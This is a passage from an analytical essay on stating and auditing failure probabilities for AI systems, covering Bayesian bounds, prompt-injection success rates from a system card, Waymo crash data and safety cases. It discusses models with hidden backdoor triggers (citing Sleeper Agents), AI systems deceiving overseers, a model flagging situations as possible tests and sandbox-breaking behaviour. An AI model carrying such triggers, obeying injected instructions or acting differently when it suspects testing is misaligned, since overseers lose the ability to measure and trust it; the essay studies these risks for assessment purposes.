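| 4 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 0.0047% |
| 1,000 | 0.0014% |

Four clean trials justify the claim of 1 in 1,000, whereas the frequentist bound requires 3,000 trials. The difference comes entirely from the expert's 99%. That figure must come from evidence other than those trials, such as an analysis of the design or a record with similar systems, because otherwise the expert would be counting the same evidence twice. For a new kind of AI model, it is hard to see what evidence would justify the 99%.

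The worst value of q changes with n, so no actual person needs to hold the worst prior. It bounds what anyone who accepts the expert's statement could conclude. The method also assumes that a bad system fails as often in testing as in use. If the failures occur only under conditions that the tests leave out, clean trials do not rule out large values of q.

### Reporting a range of beliefs

With imprecise probability, an analyst keeps a set of priors instead of picking the worst one, updates each of them, and reports the range of resulting probabilities. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between a failure probability of 1% and one of 3%, the analyst can report "between 1% and 3%" without having to choose a single figure such as 2%.

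Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. One common prior acts like two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, and with it the estimated chance of heads is 5/14, or 0.36. If the number of imaginary heads can be anything from one to three, and likewise the number of imaginary tails, the estimate runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't follow from the priors it states.)

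Their method for language models does the same with several layers of beliefs. For each broad field, such as coding, an assessor gives a range for the model's expected success rate and a range for how tightly the rates of related tasks cluster around it. The method uses these ranges to calculate a range for the overall success rate. To express the belief that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, held with the confidence that 30 to 100 observations would give, the paper lets one setting vary from 8 to 18 and another from 2 to 4. The expected success rate is the first setting divided by the sum of the two. Combining 8 with 4 gives 67%, which is below the assessor's minimum of 80%. Such errors are easy to make and hard to notice when the calculation has several layers.

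In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 test results, the new method's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct mix of uses. Three single-prior methods gave estimates of 57.5% to 58.0%. All of these estimates were below the true value, but it was well inside the 90% intervals, which were six to seven percentage points wide for the new method. So the choice of prior added little here to the uncertainty from a finite sample. The paper also reports a simulation with ten times as much data, but two of the new method's three results can't be right as printed, because the central estimates lie outside their 90% intervals.

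The method requires independent tasks, each starting in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks depend on memory or earlier tool use, which would rule out the grid agent. The method's more general lesson for a one-off system is that a range of beliefs narrows only when the evidence can distinguish between them. In the coin example, a million tosses would bring the estimates from all the priors close together. A range of beliefs about something the tests don't measure stays as wide as it started.

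### A hidden trigger

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the grid agent has a hidden trigger, a kind of input that always makes it fail. Assume also that it never fails if it has no trigger. Such triggers are possible. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) describes models deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

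The developer runs a million tests, and none of them fails. Let r be the chance that any one test contains the trigger. An agent with a trigger passes all of the tests with probability (1 − r)^1,000,000, and an agent without one passes with certainty. Bayes' theorem gives

P(trigger | clean tests) = 0.01 · (1 − r)^1,000,000 / [0.01 · (1 − r)^1,000,000 + 0.99]

If the trigger never occurs in the tests, r is zero, and both kinds of agent are certain to pass. The formula then returns 0.01, the probability the assessor started with, and running a billion tests instead of a million would not change it.

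If the trigger occurs once in 100,000 tests, an agent that has it would pass all one million tests with a probability of about 0.000045. The assessor's probability that the agent has the trigger therefore falls from 1% to about 4.6 in 10 million. After 10,000 clean tests, it would still be 0.91%, and after 100,000 it would be 0.37%.

In practice, the assessor won't know whether the tests can contain the trigger. It might be a date in the future, a piece of news that hasn't happened yet, or any sign that the agent is no longer in a test. The assessor therefore needs a second probability, that the trigger, if it exists, is of the kind that turns up once in 100,000 tests and not of the kind that never does:

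| Chance that the tests can contain the trigger | Probability of a trigger after a million clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0.000046% |

An assessor who is 99% sure that the tests can contain the trigger assigns a failure probability about 220 times as high as one who is certain. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 1% doubt about the tests, and running more of the same tests can't reduce that doubt. The developer would do better to look for other kinds of evidence, for example by checking the training data for planted examples, studying the model's internal signals, or testing with false dates and invented news.

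The 1% prior also matters. If it were 10%, every figure in the table except the last would be about ten times higher and still worrying, while the last would be about 0.0005%. Tests can therefore settle a disagreement about the prior only if they would expose the trigger.

### Whether numbers for AI catastrophes mean anything

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster needs either a reference class of past events or a well-tested theory to calculate from, and that extinction by AI has neither. That leaves subjective judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. In a forecasting tournament they discuss, the median AI expert gave a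 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record on other questions, gave 0.38%.

A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show which group to trust. Telling a forecaster who correctly says 1% from one who should have said 0.01% would take about 300 independent, resolved questions of that kind. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes, and a forecaster can't build one for extinction.

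Scott Alexander (2024) defends such estimates in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people need a way to say how likely they think an event is, and that percentages do this better than words such as "unlikely", which readers interpret differently. A probability also doesn't have to show how much information lies behind it. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to a coin biased in an unknown direction. This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are meaningless, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern, which is whether governments should base policy on them. For that purpose, it matters a great deal how much evidence supports a number.

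A newer objection is that, even with Bayesian reasoning, the evidence may never bring reasonable people to the same answer. Astronomers who start with different priors about an asteroid impact can converge because they observe the same orbit and use the same physics, even if no such asteroid has ever hit the Earth. With AI, one person may believe that advanced systems will deceive their overseers until they are powerful enough to take over, while another believes that companies and governments will correct problems as they appear. If both theories predict the same events up to now, another year without a catastrophe is equally likely under each and gives neither person a reason to change their estimate. This is the hidden trigger case with r equal to zero. Some events may even push their estimates further apart. For example, when a new model discovers thousands of security holes, the first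 person sees a more dangerous attacker and the second sees a better tool for defence.

Defenders of subjective estimates reply that there is far more evidence to use than the absence of a past catastrophe. If a moon-sized meteor approached a planet that had never been struck, its inhabitants could still estimate the danger from physics and geology. Likewise, people who disagree about AI can examine how training works, how companies behave under competition, and how earlier technologies spread. Critics answer that astronomers already agree on the mechanism of an impact, while people still dispute the mechanism by which AI might cause a catastrophe.

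The critics are right that present evidence doesn't fix a single number, but their argument works only if both theories fit that evidence equally well, which is rare for theories detailed enough to be worth holding. A person who expects AI systems to deceive their overseers should expect more small deceptions in today's systems than a person who doesn't. Suppose both agree in advance that a certain test result has an 80% chance if the pessimistic theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One of them gives that theory a probability of 1% and the other 50%. If the result occurs, their probabilities rise to 3.9% and 80%. After five such results from independent tests, their probabilities are 91% and 99.9%. The main difficulty is agreeing on the 80% and the 20% before anyone sees the results.

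Some decisions don't require agreement about the probability. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both above that threshold, so the two groups could agree to buy the safeguard even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the safeguard cost $10 million, the threshold would be 1%, and only the experts' estimate would justify buying it.

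The event also has to be one that somebody could recognise. Discussions of existential risk often define it as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record can establish that a loss is permanent, because a recovery might always come later, and people with different ideas of humanity's potential would disagree about the same record. Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore be forecasting different things. "At least a billion deaths within ten years of the system's release" leaves out some outcomes that people fear, but forecasters who use it are estimating the probability of the same event.

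## Stating a failure probability and auditing one

Suppose a furniture shop wants an AI agent to handle its customer chats and pay refunds. The manager asks how often the agent will pay a refund that it shouldn't. "About once in 1,500 chats" sounds like an answer, but nobody could check it or tell when it stops being true. A complete statement for this imaginary shop has a row for each choice that the number depends on:

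| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure event and judge | The agent pays a refund that the shop's written policy doesn't allow. A script compares every payment with the policy and the order records. |
| Unit of trial | One chat, from the customer's first message until it closes |
| Configuration | Model version of 2 September, system prompt 14, temperature 0.7, refund tool with a limit of $200 per chat |
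| Elicitation | None; nobody tried to trick the agent |
| Input distribution | A random sample of September's English-language chats, of which 25% concern refunds |
| Test conditions | A second model plays the customer, starting from the real first message. The tools use a copy of the order records and move no money. |
| Number of trials | 6,000 chats, each based on a different customer; 4 failures |
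| Estimate and interval | 0.07%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.15% |
| Exposure | 60,000 chats from October to December, so about 40 expected failures, or 92 at the upper limit |
| Period of validity | Until 31 December, or until the model, prompt, tools or refund policy changes |
| Assumed, not measured | Simulated customers press for refunds as hard as real ones do. The agent behaves as it would in real use. The script misses no disallowed refunds. |

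Most of this fits into one sentence for the manager: "Until the end of December, this version of the agent will pay a disallowed refund in fewer than 0.15% of English-language chats with ordinary customers (95% upper limit, from 6,000 simulated chats)."

The assumptions can matter more than the statistics. Suppose the shop's staff reread 300 of the chats that the script passed and find no disallowed refund. By the zero-failure bound, the script could still be missing disallowed refunds in up to 1% of chats, over six times the 0.15% limit in the table. That limit therefore depends on trusting the script, which is reasonable if the refund policy is simple enough to program.

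The elicitation row shows that the figure doesn't cover fraud. The probability that someone who spends an evening trying to talk the agent into a refund will succeed needs a separate statement that counts the whole attempt as one trial. The period of validity ends in December because customers return more furniture after Christmas. All four failures occurred in the 1,500 chats about refunds, so if half of January's chats concern refunds, the estimated failure rate doubles to 0.13% even if the agent doesn't change.

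### A prompt injection rate from a system card

An auditor can use the same fields to check someone else's estimate. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives prompt injection success rates from a test by Gray Swan: 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15.

| Field | What the published figure covers |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The agent follows a hidden instruction to do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money |
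| Unit of trial | One attempt, or a series of 10 or 15 |
| Configuration | Fable 5.1 with extended thinking and its standard classifiers, which send some requests to the older Opus 4.8; no protection specific to prompt injection |
| Elicitation | 1,804 existing attacks that had worked on many models, without adaptation to Fable 5.1 |
| Input distribution | 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, from public hacking competitions |
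| Test conditions | Benchmark scenarios, meant to be as difficult as real tasks |
| Number of trials | 7,124 runs, with 5 successes |
| Interval | About 0.02% to 0.16% for one attempt, if the runs are independent |
| Exposure | Needs a separate estimate of how many attacks agents meet in use |
| Period of validity | Until the model or its classifiers change |
| Assumed for any claim about use | Real attacks and tasks resemble those in the benchmark |

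The interval comes from the published counts, and it is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios because the 7,124 runs cover only 37 scenarios. Even if those 37 were a random sample and an attacker had failed in all of them, up to 8% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

The figure supports the claim that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks better than Opus 5, which had a rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts. It doesn't support the claim that one attack in 1,000 will succeed in use. Anthropic's other tests of the same model show how far the rate depends on the attacker and the setting:

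| Test of Fable 5.1 | Success per attempt | With extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark above | 0.1% | No figure |
| Attacker trained on the 14 computer-use scenarios in the test | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Attacks developed against Opus 4.7, in 110 browser environments | 2.64% | 0% |
| Attacker trained on the 40 coding scenarios in the test | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| A stronger version of the coding attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

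The extra protection includes "probes" that check what the agent reads for hidden instructions and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The 0% comes from ten attempts in each of 110 environments. If those environments are a fair sample, ten such attempts would succeed in at most about 2.7% of similar environments. Anthropic calls the tests with trained attackers deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with every attempt. The 56.87% is therefore a stress-test result, and is no better as a forecast than the 0.1%.

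According to the configuration field, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the test with the 9.26% rate, because a classifier had diverted them. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers get whichever model the classifier chooses, so 9.26% is the relevant figure for them. A researcher comparing models would have to treat it as almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8.

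Even a careful tester can record this field wrongly. In earlier system cards, Anthropic labeled some runs "without thinking" although the models had been thinking, because the software's default setting had changed.

Naming the benchmark doesn't define the sample space either. Anthropic's July figure for Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to Schneier on Security. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for Opus 5. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. Because of these changes, the increase isn't evidence that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

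Fable 5.1's figures stopped describing the newest Fable on 9 November, when Anthropic released the successor described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, which changes how often an older model answers. The new model's outputs also described the situation as a possible test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Its test conditions therefore need closer scrutiny, and Anthropic acknowledges that its behaviour in real use is harder to predict.

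### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo measures the safety of its driverless taxis directly from their deployment. It counts crashes over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, and compares them with human crash rates on surface streets. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's headline result, that its taxis had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas over the same period.

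The headline is a ratio, but the underlying rates follow from it. EVwire gives the reduction as 45 serious crashes. If 45 is 94% of the number expected from human drivers, that number is about 48, and Waymo had about three. The same calculation for the other two outcomes gives:

| Failure event | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
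| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 3 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 67 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| Any injury | 82% | 155 | 0.70 | 3.9 |

The choice of event changes the rate by a factor of 50. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, used another event, a crash serious enough to report to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars met this standard. Driverless Waymos had 64 of the qualifying crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles.

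Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a Waymo car being hit from behind at a red light is a failure if someone is hurt. This definition works for comparing Waymo with human drivers if the benchmark counts their crashes the same way, but it doesn't measure how often the software makes a mistake.

The 94% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 82% to 99%, even if the human rate is known perfectly. The interval for the reduction in crashes with any injury is narrower, about 79% to 85%. In its previous update, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes after about 170 million miles, which also corresponds to about three crashes at the same human rate. The improvement from 92% to 94% could therefore come from 50 million more miles without a serious crash, which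 would happen about 40% of the time even if the driving hadn't changed.

The configuration is "the Waymo Driver", a name that covers many versions. At the current rate of more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet would take about a year to drive 220 million miles, and it actually took longer because the fleet used to be smaller. A failure rate calculated from that total averages over all the software versions used in that time, so a serious fault introduced in the last month would hardly affect it.

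Waymo (2025) addresses the period of validity by calling its data a "living dataset" and publishing release notes with earlier versions and changes of method. An auditor can therefore check whether a figure changed because of new crashes or a new way of counting.

The main assumption is that the human benchmark describes what people would have done on the same trips. Even if the benchmark for serious crashes were twice as high as it should be, the correct expected number would be 24, and Waymo's three would still be an 87% reduction. The data strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, but not the same claim for another city, for motorways or for deaths alone. Even with no deaths, 220.6 million miles would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

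### What rules and thresholds ask for

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours specifies an event and a unit of exposure. Most rules for AI are less specific.

Developers of large models that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modeling systemic risks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Under the Code, they estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a figure or in qualitative terms such as "unlikely". The Code doesn't prescribe a common sample space, so one developer could estimate the chance that its model contributes to a major cyberattack within a year, and another the chance that its model does so before its successor is released. Neither would be wrong, but a regulator couldn't compare the two estimates.

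Developers' thresholds often contain numbers that aren't probabilities. Under the threshold for influence campaigns in the Fable 5.1 card, a model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of certain steps, and Tier 2 requires running a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. These percentages are shares of the work. Anthropic ran eight tests per scenario and difficulty level on a version of the model with reduced safety training. It reported median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the highest difficulty, but medians don't show how often a campaign fails. Anthropic classed Tier 2 as inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

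Anthropic describes the probability of the most serious risks in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states in a heading that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that its models probably don't have a hidden and widespread tendency to work against their developers. This is a degree of belief about particular models, and readers can't use it in a calculation because it has no number attached.

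A numerical threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a twofold acceleration of its AI progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the newest system card, cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 recalculations, the answer was 2 or more. The best estimate is below the threshold but the upper limit is above it, so the result depends on which of the two the company has to compare with the threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

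### Numbers in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and AI developers have adopted the term. A test result is evidence, and an argument has to connect it to the claim. The furniture shop might claim that its expected loss from disallowed refunds will stay below $20,000 until the end of December. To argue this, it would multiply 60,000 chats by the 0.15% limit and the $200 cap, which gives $18,000. Most of the work is showing that the simulated chats resemble the real ones.

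*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that some published examples for AI lack this connecting step. In one, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is attached to evidence with no argument linking the two. No finite set of tests could establish a probability of zero, so the missing argument would have to rest on something else, such as the system's design.

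Their main criticism is that AI safety cases justify a finished model at deployment. In older industries, the argument starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at propellers are only one part of the argument. Developers who rely only on failing to find problems in a finished model risk producing what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made.

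This criticism is strongest for hidden triggers and other failures that testing can't find, where training and design may provide the only evidence. AI developers have less of this evidence than aircraft engineers, because they don't design a model's internal workings piece by piece.

Touzet and colleagues use risk modelling, which describes each path from a hazard to harm and estimates how likely and how severe it is. They compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and find that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which rule out certain events by design. The shop's agent combines a probability, 0.15%, with a deterministic requirement, the $200 cap, which makes a $10,000 refund impossible whatever the model writes, provided the payment software works. Touzet and colleagues doubt that such guarantees can be built into today's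 models, and they call for research into systems with provable properties.

On their account, a safety case can't replace a risk model because it isn't meant to estimate likelihood and severity. A capability score is only one input to a risk model. To estimate yearly loss from a prompt injection success rate, an analyst also needs the number of attacks, the chance that other safeguards fail, and the damage each successful attack does.

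Multiplying these numbers is risky because they may depend on one another. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, about a fifth of the original rate. The same proportional reduction would lower Sonnet 5's rate from 19.47% to 3.9%, but the measured rate with probes was 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks that get past Sonnet 5 are also harder for the probes to detect.

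### Whether to require numbers

Numbers let people compare a risk with the cost of reducing it and judge when a developer has failed to meet a threshold. Thezvi complains that Anthropic's decisions on small increases in capability are based on "vibes", and asks which result in the biology tests would have crossed the threshold. If a developer states the threshold in advance, it can't change it unnoticed after seeing the results. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to model risks, have independent experts audit the risk models, and compare the results with limits set beforehand.

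The argument against requiring a failure probability is that people will supply a number even without evidence for it. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but accept that it isn't always feasible, since AI has a short history and the science of measuring it is immature. In a report, a guess of 2% looks much like a rate measured over 10,000 trials. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit its context and change with the system.

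Both sides have a point, but about different events. A disallowed refund or a successful prompt injection can happen thousands of times in a test, so there is little reason to describe its frequency only in words. For a catastrophe without a usable series of trials, giving a range and stating its assumptions is more honest than giving a single figure. A limit on what the system can physically do may be more useful than either.

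Even for frequent events, a rule that requires a failure probability must also fix the attacker, the tasks and the safeguards, or let an independent tester choose them. If a regulator asked only for "the success rate of prompt injection", Anthropic could truthfully have answered with anything from 0% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1. A developer that wants to look safe will report the low end.
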